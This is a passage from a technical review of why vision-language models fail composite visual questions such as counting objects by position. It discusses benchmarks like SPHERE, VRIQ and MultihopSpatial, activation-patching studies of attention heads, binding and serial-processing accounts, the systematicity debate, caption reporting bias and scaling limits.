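A tester can instead keep the picture and tell the model the correct answer to a simpler question. Zhang and colleagues did this for the reasoning questions in SPHERE, but not for those that combine two basic skills. In one photograph, a laptop stands against the bars of a window. The simpler question is what is behind the laptop, and the final one is whether someone sitting at the desk can move the laptop away from them or towards them.

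On such questions about moving objects, giving models the correct intermediate answer raised accuracy from 55.0% to 76.9% for Qwen2-VL 72B and from 63.3% to 76.4% for GPT-4o. Fourteen of the 20 models improved and six got worse, with InstructBLIP losing 7 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models sometimes can't connect the fact they are given with the question. On questions about hidden objects, all 20 models improved, by between 1.5 and 13 points.

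Qwen2-VL 72B's gain of 22 points looks like a failure to use what it had seen, but missing facts could explain most of it. The model got 68.5% of the simpler questions right, and with two options each, that suggests it knew the answer to 37% of them. Suppose it would score 76.9% on the final question whenever it knew the fact and 50% otherwise. Its expected score without help is then

0.37 × 76.9% + 0.63 × 50% ≈ 60%.

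It scored 55.0%. With 200 questions, a difference of 5 points could be due to chance. GPT-4o did slightly better than the same calculation predicts.

Giving a model the answer to a sub-question supplies a fact and also indicates that the fact matters. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports that scores rose 18 points when models received sub-questions along with the correct answers. The rise could come from the facts, from having the question broken into steps, or from both. Giving models the sub-questions without the answers would help to separate the two effects.

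In *What Breaks in Multi-Image Schema Application?*, Xu and Li (2026) asked models to find two characters in a series of 16 images, note what they looked like and look up their code names in a codebook that was also an image. A written description of the characters alone raised accuracy by 54.6 points, while a written codebook alone did not help. With both, every model scored 100%. When asked only what the characters looked like, the models were right 49.1% of the time. The main obstacle was therefore getting the information out of the images, since the models could combine the two results once they had them in words.

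### VRIQ and the model's own description

*VRIQ* checks whether the model described the picture correctly before it answered. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026) wrote and collected its 1,391 puzzles, which are of the kind found in IQ tests. For 209 of them, such as finding the odd one out among several photographs, they prepared correct descriptions that don't give away the rule. The model describes the puzzle and solves it in the same response. GPT-5.2 then judges the description, and its judgements matched those of human judges 92.8% of the time.

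The last column here is a new calculation from the published scores. All figures are percentages:

| | Correct descriptions | Right answers after a correct description | Right answers after an incorrect description |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6-Mistral-7B | 12.0 | 52.0 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.2 | 69.2 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 92.3 | 90.7 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6 | 91.1 | 90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.7 | 88.1 | 88 |

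Even after a correct description, the three strongest models got 9% to 12% of the puzzles wrong. They may have failed to find the rule rather than failed to join perception and reasoning. When the researchers supplied correct descriptions alongside the pictures, GPT-4o still missed roughly 10% to 17% of each type of puzzle. The researchers didn't run this test on the two newer models.

The accuracy of the description made almost no difference for those newer models. Claude Opus 5 solved 27 of the 30 puzzles it had described incorrectly, while GPT-4o solved 2 of 16. The newer models can reason before they write anything visible, so they may have used details they left out of the description. A written description is therefore a poor record of what these models saw, and conditioning on it can't isolate the reasoning step.

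Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of only one model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It averaged 67.3% at medium effort and 70.9% at high effort on all the puzzles made of abstract shapes, and 66.1% and 67.0% on those made from photographs and realistic images. More effort raised its score on abstract sequences by 15 points but lowered its score on puzzles about three-dimensional shapes by about 5. They ran each setting only once, so some of these changes may be chance. But extra computation did not help consistently, so it may not account for every gain from a cascade.

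Image tools had a larger effect. OpenAI's o3 rose from 55.8% to 82.7% on the realistic puzzles when it could crop, rotate and measure the images with code. The tools gave it better views of the images, more computation and a new way to calculate, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of these.

### Failures on individual questions

As in the caption tests, gains on some questions can mask failures on others when scores are averaged. *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter measure. A question counts as a composition failure if the model extracts the necessary facts correctly in one call, solves the question from the correct facts in another, and still gets it wrong when asked directly. This measure resembles the conditional gap that Press and colleagues used for text. Testers should ask each question several times, since a model whose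 answers vary will sometimes fail by chance.

Ding and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B on edited pictures of familiar things, such as a pig with an extra leg. The model drew the right number of boxes around the parts it had to count in 95 of 332 cases, and it always answered correctly when a sentence stated the number. But when asked directly, it got only 7 of those 95 questions right. It probably answered from its knowledge of how many parts such things usually have, which it couldn't do when counting apples beside a box. Putting the model's own boxes into the prompt before the question fixed the failure when the boxes were right.

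## Evidence from inside the models

When Qwen3-VL-8B boxed the right number of animal parts but then gave the wrong total, its answers couldn't show where in the network the right number was lost. Researchers can investigate this by changing a network's internal values while it answers. This requires full access to the model, so such experiments use open models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The results may not hold for the strongest closed models.

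### Swapping the output of one attention head

Each layer of a transformer contains several units called attention heads, which work in parallel to pass information between positions. One head might draw mainly on the parts of a picture that show apples, and another on the words of the question. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 784 heads.

Activation patching tests whether a head affects the answer. *Counting Circuits* applies it to pairs of pictures that have the same layout but a different number of black dots, such as three and five. The procedure has three steps:

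1. Give the model the picture with five dots, ask how many there are, and record the head's output.
2. Give it the picture with three dots and the same question, but replace the head's output with the recorded one.
3. Let the rest of the network run as usual, and see whether the answer moves from "three" towards "five".

Even a small shift is visible in the logits, the raw scores the model gives to every possible next word. Suppose that for the picture with three dots, the model normally gives "three" a score of 8 and "five" a score of 5, and that after the swap the scores are 7 and 6. The model still answers "three", but the head has narrowed the gap between the two scores from 3 points to 1, so it contributes to the count.

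### How a count reaches the answer

*Counting Circuits* first swapped all the vectors for one picture with those for another, one layer at a time, in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Up to about layer 15, this usually changed the answer to the other picture's count. In later layers it had much less effect, while swapping the vector at the end of the prompt had a growing effect that peaked at layer 23. The count therefore seems to move from the picture's vectors to the end of the prompt between about layers 15 and 23.

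Only 43 of the 784 attention heads clearly affected the count. Some of those in layers 18 to 24 draw on the objects in the picture and produce outputs that correspond to number words. Others, in later layers, draw mostly on the text and seem to collect the earlier heads' outputs.

The researchers also listed the 20 most important heads for each of several tasks. They report an overlap of more than 33% between counting and tasks that need more reasoning, measured as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either, which means at least 10 heads are shared. Composite questions may reuse the shared heads for counting, or these heads may do something more general, such as passing on information from the picture.

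Better counting carried over only slightly to other tasks. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on simple dots and polygons, with some adjustments to its attention heads, raised its accuracy on other counting tests by 8.4 points on average. The average gain on three general benchmarks was 1.5 points, and none of the three specifically tests counting combined with position.

Alghisi and colleagues propose that the count is already present in the last layer and that models misread it when choosing a word. They trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to read the count from each layer. They then retrained only the output layer, which raised accuracy by up to 21%. *Counting Circuits* argues that a successful probe is weak evidence of what the model worked out, because a probe can read the count from such simple pictures with over 99% accuracy before the model has processed them. This also weakens the retraining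 result, since retraining the output layer is much like fitting a probe to the last layer. However, retraining also helped with real photographs, where the count is harder to read off.

### DISCO: heads for one skill and heads for two

Li and Li used a method they call DISCO to look for attention heads that matter for one skill but not for others, and then to test whether composite questions rely on those heads. To make pairs of pictures for activation patching, they took SPHERE's questions on counting, position, size and distance and edited each photograph so that the right answer changed.

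The answer format could mislead such a search. If the right answer is option B, a head that helps the model write the letter B will look important for counting. Li and Li therefore asked for some answers as letters and others as content, such as "4 people", and redrew the photographs as cartoons and oil paintings. They scored each head by its average effect multiplied by the share of cases where the effect was positive, so a head that matters in only one format gets a low score.

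A head qualifies as a counting head if its counting score is high enough and is at least λ times its highest score for any other skill. With λ = 2, a head that scores 1.5 for counting and 0.6 for position qualifies, but one that scores 1.5 and 1.0 doesn't. For each skill, Li and Li chose the λ that gave the highest separability:

separability = effect on the target skill − largest effect on any other skill.

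They patched the chosen heads and measured the share of answers that switched to the edited picture's answer. They also erased the heads, by zeroing or reversing their outputs, and measured the share of answers that went from right to wrong. In both cases they subtracted the effect of doing the same to an equal number of random heads from the same layers.

On held-out questions, average separability was 28.4 points for Qwen2.5-VL, 32.6 for Qwen3-VL and 20.0 for Gemma-4. Position was the least distinct skill in Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4, where erasing the position heads harmed another skill more than it harmed position.

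Controlling for answer format made a large difference. Heads chosen using only content answers had a separability of 40.1 on content answers but 6.7 on letters. Heads chosen using both formats had a separability of 32.5 on content answers and 14.9 on letters. *Counting Circuits* used only numerical answers, so some of its 43 heads may help to write numbers rather than to count.

For composite questions, Li and Li erased the heads for both skills and compared the damage with erasing one skill's heads plus enough random heads to make the numbers equal:

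composability = loss(A and B) − the larger of loss(A and random) and loss(B and random).

Each loss is the share of questions on which the answer changes from right to wrong. If the three losses are 40%, 30% and 25%, composability is 10 points. These are the results:

| | Position + size | Counting + position | Distance + size | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 12.82 | 8.28 | −2.12 | 6.33 |
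| Qwen3-VL | 13.65 | 2.30 | 8.47 | 8.14 |
| Gemma-4 | 2.42 | −1.53 | 8.92 | 3.27 |

The averages are small but positive. Heads chosen by three earlier methods averaged at most 2.6. For counting combined with position, the pair of skills needed for the apples question, the figure is near zero for Qwen3-VL and negative for Gemma-4. If Li and Li used all 169 of SPHERE's questions on this pair, 2.3 points corresponds to about four questions.

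The skill pairs in DISCO don't match those in Zhang and colleagues' SPHERE. Position with size has the highest composability in both Qwen models, but SPHERE has no questions that combine those two skills. Li and Li may have mislabelled distance with counting, a SPHERE pair that DISCO leaves out, or they may have made new questions. Without position with size, the average composability is 3.1 for Qwen2.5-VL, 5.4 for Qwen3-VL and 3.7 for Gemma-4.

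A low score also doesn't show that a composite question uses only one of the skills. Suppose every right answer depends on both sets of heads. Erasing either set would then spoil all the answers, erasing both could do no further harm, and composability would be zero. If erasing one set spoils 40% of the answers and erasing the other independently spoils 30%, erasing both spoils

1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 58%,

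which gives a composability of 18 points.

Another of Li and Li's comparisons is easier to interpret. On questions that combine counting with position, erasing the heads for those two skills did more harm than erasing the heads for size and distance. The difference was 29 points in Qwen2.5-VL, 35 in Qwen3-VL and 5 in Gemma-4. This is good evidence that some composite questions draw on the heads used for single skills, at least in the Qwen models. But on questions that combine distance with size, erasing the supposedly irrelevant heads did slightly more harm than erasing the relevant ones in all three models.

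DISCO can't explain why models fail composite questions, because it counts only right answers that become wrong. When a model fails, it might use the same heads but with poor information reaching them, or it might not use them at all. To find out which, researchers would have to repair wrong answers, as studies of a different problem have tried to do.

### Features attached to the wrong object

A model may detect every feature in a picture and still attach one to the wrong object. For example, it may report a red square when the picture has a green square and a red circle. Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the task of keeping track of which features belong together. People make the same mistakes when they have to judge a scene at a glance.

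Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* that trouble binding features to objects explains many VLM failures. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two other models to look for a green L among red Ls and green Ts. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number of objects grew. When the target was the only green object, the models always answered correctly, even with 50 other objects present, so crowding alone can't explain the errors.

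The models also made more mistakes in describing scenes when objects shared features in ways that made them easy to mix up. For instance, a model shown a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle might report a yellow X. Splitting a scene into separate pictures raised GPT-4V's accuracy from 80% to 91% in judging how two objects were related, and from 85% to 100% in listing all the features. But binding doesn't explain every failure. Gemini Ultra 1.5 listed all the features correctly from a single picture, yet got only 56% of the two-option analogy questions right.

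Their counting results are harder to interpret. Models counted best when every object had a different colour and shape, as the binding account predicts. But the prompt required them to describe each object before giving the total, and distinct objects are easier to list without repeating or missing one. In *Counting Circuits*, where models gave only a number, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did better on identical black dots (76%) than on multi-coloured polygons (54%), although LLaVA-1.5 did worse on the dots.

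Binding errors also suggest that a model represents objects by combining reusable parts. If it had a separate code for "red square", a green square and a red circle would not activate that code. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, found support for this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where objects that share a colour or a shape have partly similar codes. When the model searched for a target among other objects, the wrong objects it attended to were mainly those that shared a feature with the target.

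In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) tried to repair such errors. They gave Qwen2-VL-7B a grid of coloured shapes and a caption describing all but one, then asked it to describe the remaining shape. Some attention heads, mostly in layers 18 to 21, compute the position of the undescribed object. Others, in layers 21 to 27, use that position to retrieve its colour and shape. When the researchers swapped the position signals of two objects, the model gave the other object's colour 93% to 99% of the time.

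These position signals were weaker when objects shared features. The researchers replaced the weak signals with average ones from grids of distinct objects:

| Grid | Distinct objects | Shared features | Shared features, signal replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy, so poor position signals are probably one cause of the errors. However, the new signal also identified the correct square, so it completed part of the task for the model, as supplying a correct intermediate answer would.

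Binding may fail somewhere other than the image encoder. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) made pictures with 18 of 64 possible coloured shapes and trained probes to tell which were present. They recovered 92.2% of the information about which colours and shapes went together from all the vectors that the encoder DINOv2 produces for parts of the picture, and 48.5% from its single summary vector. Most generative VLMs receive the full set of vectors, while CLIP compares captions with a single one, which may help explain why CLIP does worse on caption tests. But these probes show only that the vectors contain the information, and a language model may not use it.

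### Items that need checking one at a time

People avoid binding errors by looking at one object after another. Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025), in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, propose that VLMs do worse than people on tasks that require this. They used people's response times to estimate how much step-by-step work each task needs, and tested models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

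Models were less accurate on tasks that took people longer. The correlation between model accuracy and people's response time was −0.73 across 37 geometric concepts, where the task was to find the odd one out of six figures, and −0.88 across angles in a test of whether a rotated letter was also mirrored. People mostly stayed more accurate than the models by taking more time. These correlations are weak evidence for the explanation, because people also take longer on tasks that are hard for other reasons. People and models tended to make errors on the same geometric concepts.

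Budny and colleagues also let models work step by step. Models trained to reason in text counted separate shapes of different colours with 99.7% accuracy, but did not improve significantly when the shapes overlapped. OpenAI's o3, which could crop and rotate the pictures, counted separate shapes perfectly whether or not their colours differed, but it didn't improve on overlapping ones either. Models improved when they could name or isolate each object, as the serial account predicts. The overlapping shapes might be hard for a different reason, such as difficulty in seeing where one ends and the next begins.

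Haputhanthri and colleagues connected the two accounts by training models to point, which means writing down each object's coordinates before answering. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to do this and another to answer directly, using pictures with up to ten objects. On pictures with 11 to 15 objects, the pointing version still counted well, while the direct version's accuracy fell to 0%. In a search task, they trained both versions on scenes with one target and tested them on targets with new pairings of colour and letter. Both were almost perfect with one target, but only the pointing version still did well with several, even though having more targets should have made the task easier.

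The 0% may exaggerate the difference. This training gave the direct version no correct answers above ten, so it may have learned not to give one. The pointing version numbered each object as it went, so it could continue past ten. It also learned from the location, colour and shape of every object, while the direct version learned only from the total. On real photographs, both versions did poorly even with the numbers they had trained on.

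Pointing seems to change how a model processes a picture. In Molmo-7B, which was trained to point, attention moves from object to object as the model writes their coordinates. When Haputhanthri and colleagues replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for a later one, the model wrote the later object's coordinates and continued from there, skipping the objects in between.

### What each account predicts for composite questions

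The accounts predict different effects on a question such as "How many apples are to the left of the box?":

| Account | When accuracy should fall most | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | when objects share colours, shapes or other features | separate pictures, or stronger position signals |
| Serial processing | when the model must check many objects | pointing, cropping or listing |
| Misreading the last layer | when the output layer handles the answer badly | retraining the output layer |

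DISCO adds that damaging the heads for counting or position should lower composite accuracy, but it doesn't predict which questions a model will fail.

The binding and serial accounts overlap, since checking objects one at a time is a way to prevent binding errors. A tester could tell them apart by varying the number of apples and how similar they look, and requiring an immediate answer so that the model can't list them. If similar apples lower accuracy when the number stays the same, that favours the binding account. If extra apples lower it even when they all look different, that favours the serial account. The loss of accuracy among parts of the same type in long captions looks like a binding problem, but could also come from having more parts to check.

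Both accounts predict mistakes in plain counting too, so explaining a composition gap requires an additional factor. In the apples question, the model also has to attach a position to each apple. A binding failure would put some apples on the wrong side of the box, and a serial failure would become more likely with each extra apple. Neither clearly predicts the error that MIRAGE describes, in which a model ignores the restriction and gives roughly the total.

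Activation patching could test for that error directly. A tester would take two pictures of the same five apples and a box, one with three apples to the left of the box and one with all five there, and swap the outputs of the position heads between the two. If the answer didn't move from "three" towards "five", those heads would probably not be influencing which apples the model counts. Li and Li couldn't run this test because their composite questions had no such pairs of pictures.

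## Do the gaps show a limit on generalisation?

Studies of models' internals have not settled why models fail composite questions, and researchers interpret the gaps very differently. Some see a basic limit of neural networks. Others blame weak single skills or training that omits what the questions require, and some expect the gaps to disappear as models improve. More than one explanation can be right. A model may miscount the apples to the left of a box because it counts badly, because its training included few such questions, or both.

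### A basic limit

Applied to VLMs, Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about systematicity runs roughly as follows:

1. A system with a general ability to count and a general ability to judge position can use the two together on any objects.
2. VLMs often answer the separate questions correctly and the combined one incorrectly.
3. What they have learned is therefore specific to certain kinds of question.
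4. Nothing in a network's design ensures that training will produce general abilities, so more training won't reliably remove the failures.

Guo and colleagues come close to this view. They call the failures on pictures with several types of shape "a fundamental empirical limitation of current VLMs", and mention them alongside mathematical results on what transformers can't compute. But they don't prove any such result about counting 20 shapes. Their evidence is the scores of eight models, which better supports a claim about current models than one about a fundamental limit.

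The third premise is too strong as a claim about networks in general. In experiments by Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, a transformer handled held-out pairs of attributes almost as well as familiar ones, provided training had included enough different pairings. The fourth premise is easier to defend. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues point out in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) that Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed only that learning by association can't guarantee systematic behaviour. Their claim could still be true if one network generalises well, and a failure in one network doesn't show that all networks must fail.

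### Lake and Baroni's answer

Lake and Baroni, who introduced SCAN, later claimed to have met the challenge. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they trained a standard network on a long series of small language puzzles, a method they call meta-learning for compositionality (MLC). Each puzzle has its own invented words and rules. For example, the network might learn from examples that "dax" means RED, "wif" means GREEN and "dax fep" means RED RED RED. It should then answer "wif fep" with GREEN GREEN GREEN. Because the meanings change from puzzle to puzzle, memorising them doesn't help.

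In *Can neural networks learn fast, like children do?*, written for ICREA, the Catalan research institution where he works, Baroni gives the example of a network that has learned "twice" and can interpret "to tiktok twice" immediately after learning the verb "to tiktok". The SCAN networks failed to do this with "jump". Of the seven models that Lake and Baroni compared, only the one trained with MLC was both as systematic and as flexible as people.

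Some later work supports them. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes a network that learned to combine rules from examples in its prompt, much as people do, though ordinary training had failed to teach it this. Large language models trained on ordinary text showed the same ability.

Critics reply that good scores don't answer the original argument. According to *Explainability Through Systematicity*, Fodor and Pylyshyn not only predicted that networks would do badly, but also argued that thought must have a language-like structure, since that would explain why it is systematic. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) objects that Lake and Baroni never explain how their training guarantees systematic behaviour, or why such behaviour occurs when it does. It adds that the results depend heavily on details of the training data,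 and that the networks don't behave systematically. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) had already reported a "severe lack of compositionality" in the method.

Willkomm and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. They retrained Lake and Baroni's network, which then scored 95.2% on the standard test. However, 178 of the test's 200 sets of rules used combinations of rule types that had also appeared in training, so the test differed from training mostly in which words went with which meanings.

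The network then received examples of two rules, one that reverses the order of its parts and one that keeps it, and had to apply them in a chain. It got no reverse-keep-reverse chains right, although in 98.8% of cases it answered both the inner part and the outer step correctly when tested on them separately. On keep-reverse-keep chains, it scored 2.6%. It got every equally long chain right when the chain used only the reversing rule, so length was not the problem. In most of its wrong answers to reverse-keep-reverse chains, it reversed at every step.

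This is a conditional gap of almost 100%. Lake and Baroni expected their method to work only on puzzles like those in training, but these chains used familiar types of rule and familiar lengths. The result shows that a model can still fail badly and unexpectedly after extensive practice at combining rules. It doesn't show that people would do better, because nobody has tested them on these chains.

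The problem may extend to pictures. Willkomm and colleagues cite a study that applied the same kind of training to visual puzzles. Without two-step combinations in the training data, accuracy on three-step combinations fell from 87% to 21%.

### Weak parts

A model that is often wrong about counts and positions will be wrong even more often about questions that need both. Errors in the single skills may therefore explain the whole gap, without any separate failure to combine them. The product baseline is the simplest form of this explanation. In many tests, the single skills are weak enough for it to be plausible. The best model that Guo and colleagues tested miscounted two times in five when the picture contained only one type of shape, and the best that Chae and colleagues tested missed more than a quarter of their questions on basic geometric skills.

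Newer tests show how much of a large drop in accuracy can be explained by multiplying the accuracies on single skills. *MultihopSpatial* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,500 questions about photographs that require one, two or three steps. A three-step question might ask for the farthest rectangular object in front of a certain person. Half of the questions also require the model to take another perspective. In results reported in March 2026, the average accuracy of 37 models fell from 66.2% on one-step questions to 42.1% on three-step questions. With a change of perspective, it fell from 31.9% to 17.7%.

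The predictions in this table are new calculations for two of the best models. They assume that every step is as hard as a one-step question and correct for guessing among four options. All figures are percentages:

| | One step | Two steps, predicted | Two steps, actual | Three steps, predicted | Three steps, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.4 | 79 | 81.2 | 70 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 76.4 | 60 | 63.6 | 49 | 55.7 |
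| Gemini 3 Pro, change of perspective | 71.1 | 53 | 36.8 | 42 | 39.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, change of perspective | 65.6 | 47 | 49.7 | 37 | 36.1 |

Seven of the eight scores are close to the prediction or above it. The exception is Gemini 3 Pro's score on two-step questions with a change of perspective, which was 16 points below the prediction and lower than its score on three-step questions. Something else may have made those two-step questions unusually hard for it. The benchmark also has no one-step questions about attributes such as shape or colour, so the assumption that all steps are equally hard is only a guess.

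In *Geometric Parrots*, Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) asked several questions about each computer-drawn scene, ranging from direct observation to integrating several steps. In October 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 82.8% on observation, 76.6% on relations, 65.3% on measurement and 52.4% on integration. Claude Opus 5 scored 80.2%, 76.0%, 60.9% and 47.3%. Jawaid and colleagues take the low integration scores as a sign that failures are concentrated in compositional reasoning. But multiplying the first three scores predicts integration scores of only 41% for Gemini and 37% for Claude, and both models scored about 10 points higher. Errors on the same scene probably overlap, and some integration questions may not require all three skills. Always giving the most common answer would also get 27.5% of the integration questions right.

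Multiplying single-skill accuracies doesn't explain every gap, though. On ComPABench, a model's composite score with images was lower than its single-skill errors could account for, even if those errors never overlapped. Lee and colleagues describe a question on which three models wrote down the condition "in front of" while reasoning, then chose an object that didn't meet it. One example doesn't show how common this error is, but it resembles the one in MIRAGE where models ignore the restriction and count everything.

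The explanation can also become too flexible. After seeing a low composite score, a tester can nearly always find another skill that the question might require, or suppose that it requires the same skill more often. The explanation is testable only if the tester decides which skills the question requires, and how many times it uses each, before looking at the composite scores.

### What captions leave out

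A third group of researchers looks for the cause in training. They argue that models learn largely from captions, that people writing captions seldom mention counts or positions, and that collecting more captions of the same kind doesn't change this. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (February 2026) tested each of these claims in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*.

They call the pattern reporting bias. People tend to say only as much as a listener needs, so they write "a cat and a dog" rather than "a cat left of a dog", and "a group of cats" rather than "six cats". To find out how often training data states such things, Kamath and colleagues searched for words like "right of" and numbers, then checked 100 matches of each kind by hand to estimate how many really described the picture. They also tested models on photographs of two objects, with four possible relations, and on counting between 2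 and 10 objects. All figures are percentages:

| Training data | Texts stating a spatial relation | Texts stating a count | Model | Spatial score | Counting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B, captions from the web | 0.1 | 1.7 | CLIP, five versions | 26–31 | 43–64 |
| LLaVA-1.5's data | 4.7 | 6.0 | LLaVA-1.5 13B | 61.7 | 48.9 |
| Molmo's data | 2.2 | 16.8 | Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 |

Guessing would score 25% on spatial relations and 11% on counting, and people scored 100% on both. For comparison, the word "black" alone occurs in 3.2% of LAION's captions.

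More data of the same kind helped little. Kamath and colleagues compared 32 CLIP models of different sizes, trained on between 80 million and 2 billion captions. Spatial accuracy did not improve with scale, and counting improved so slowly that reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computation. Adding translated captions from other languages didn't help either, so speakers of those languages seem to leave out the same details as English speakers.

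People include counts and positions more often when asked to. Kamath and colleagues had different groups caption the same 100 photographs. With the instructions used for COCO, 23 captions stated a count and 8 a spatial relation. With Molmo's instructions, which ask for both, 43 stated a count and 21 a spatial relation.

The evidence that such data improves models is weaker. Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 13B on 26,000 examples, 39% of them involving counting, raised its counting score from 49.8% to 54.4%. Fine-tuning it on the same number of ordinary examples raised the score to 50.7%. On a test of 507 questions, the difference between the two fine-tuned models is about 19 answers, and chance could account for much of it.

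The frequencies also do not predict the scores closely. Spatial relations appear half as often in Molmo's data as in LLaVA's, yet Molmo scored 26 points higher on them. Molmo also trained on object coordinates, which the text search left out. Although counts are rarer in their data, most versions of CLIP counted at least as well as LLaVA-1.5, perhaps because the counting test used pictures from LAION.

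The title's claim about scale is also too strong, since LLaVA-1.5's spatial score rose from 37.6% with 7 billion parameters to 61.7% with 13 billion. Even a small model can do well, as Qwen2-VL 7B scored 98.3% on spatial relations and 85.8% on counting. Qwen2-VL's training data isn't fully public, so we can't tell whether better captions explain its scores.

Missing captions can't fully explain the gaps in older models. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, found that spatial words were rare in LAION. But fine-tuning models on captions that contain such words, or on wrong captions that differ only in the spatial word, made no dramatic difference. The training objective may also contribute, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues argued about CLIP, because a model can often match pictures to captions without using word order.

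These studies test single skills, so they mainly explain why the parts are weak. But the same reasoning suggests that combinations are much rarer still. If counts and spatial relations occur independently in LAION's captions, the share that contains both is

0.017 × 0.001 = 0.000017,

or 17 in a million, which is about 34,000 of 2 billion captions. Detailed captions may mention both more often than this, but many of them won't say how many objects stand on one side of something.

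Training on composite questions improves accuracy on them, as expected if the data is the problem. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL 4B with reinforcement learning on 6,791 questions like those in their benchmark. Its benchmark score rose from 37.8% to 62.9%, close to the 64.7% of Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the 37 models tested. It gained only 0.2 to 2.8 points on five other spatial tests, so it seems to have learned mainly how to answer the benchmark's kind of question.

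Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept all of this, because a model that needs practice with each new kind of combination is like a person who learns English from a phrase book. Explaining the gaps by training counts against a basic limit only if practice with some combinations carries over to others. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found that it did for pairs of attributes, but there is much less evidence that it does for whole visual skills.

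### Larger models, longer reasoning and tools

Optimists expect larger models, longer reasoning and image tools to close the remaining gaps without any change in how networks combine skills. They can point to how quickly scores have risen. In *VRIQ*, for example, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 averaged 35.5% on abstract puzzles and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 70.9%, both in tests published in 2026.

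Yan, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why is Grounded Reasoning Useful?*, measured an even larger jump. Their test, BrickVision, shows piles of toy bricks that are hard to tell apart in words. One of its four tasks combines counting with a spatial relation. For example, the model may have to count only those 2×4 bricks that directly support a 1×1 brick. These are the results from November 2026, in percentages:

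| | Counting by relation | All four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.4 | 18.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.2 | 68.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.4 | 14.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.8 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8.5 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned on these tasks | 95.3 | 82.9 |

GPT-6 Astra scored 84.8% at finding the odd pile out and 90.0% at matching a piece to its outline, but got three in four of the composite counting questions wrong. The test did not include plain counting of the same bricks, so we can't tell how many of these errors come from combining two skills. The small Qwen model did far better after it trained on worked solutions that gave the coordinates of each brick, so whatever held GPT-6 Astra back does not limit all networks. But the Qwen model had practised this exact kind of question, so its score is not evidence of generalisation.

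Higher accuracy on single skills can also narrow the gap, even if the model gets no better at combining them. If a model has the same accuracy a on two independent skills, its product baseline is a², which is a − a² below its single-skill accuracy. This difference is 25 points when a is 50%, 16 points at 80% and about 5 points at 95%. A developer who raised both skills from 80% to 95% would therefore see the gap shrink by more than two thirds, even if the model combined them only as well as before. Users would benefit, since they mainly care whether the answer is right, but the smaller gap would be little evidence of better generalisation.

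The results of Jawaid and colleagues did not yet show this shrinking in October 2026. The best and worst of ten commercially hosted models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Inkling, both scored about 31 points lower on integration than on observation. However, Inkling's integration score was already at the level it would get by always giving the most common answer, so it could hardly fall further.

Such trends are harder to interpret when a test is built from a model's own failures. *PolyComp* (August 2026), a test of three-dimensional spatial reasoning, has 120 problems, of which GPT-5.5 had missed 100. GPT-5.5's implied score is therefore 17% because of how the researchers chose the problems, and a later model may score higher partly because some of GPT-5.5's errors were due to chance.

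Longer reasoning has helped, but not specifically with combinations. In Lee and colleagues' March 2026 results, models that reason before answering scored about 10 points higher than the others on one-step questions and 11 points higher on three-step ones. When questions also required a change of perspective, the advantage shrank from 12 points to 5. Yan and colleagues found that training an 8-billion-parameter model to write down coordinates as it reasoned improved counting by 2 to 3 points over reasoning in words alone. The training brought no clear gain on any of six tests of spatial reasoning, and accuracy fell on three. Tools have produced larger gains, as with o3 in *VRIQ*.

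Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, asked directly where scaling stops. In this October 2026 study, they tested 26 open models, with language models of 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on four sets of questions about high-resolution images. They also varied the size of the images, which changes the number of visual tokens. They then fitted the equation

error = floor + A / Nᵅ + B / Rᵝ,

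where N is the size of the language model, R is the number of visual tokens, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. The second and third terms shrink as N and R grow, but the floor remains. With α = 0.19, a typical value for the InternVL models, doubling the language model removes about 12% of the second term and none of the floor.

Zhao and colleagues also calculated the average accuracy for each question and series of models, over all the sizes they tried. The average was between 20% and 90% in 49.4% of cases, and scale generally helped on these questions. It was above 90% in another 20.0% of cases and below 20% in the remaining 30.7%. In the group below 20%, the average probability of the right answer rose by only 1.4 points between the smallest and largest settings.

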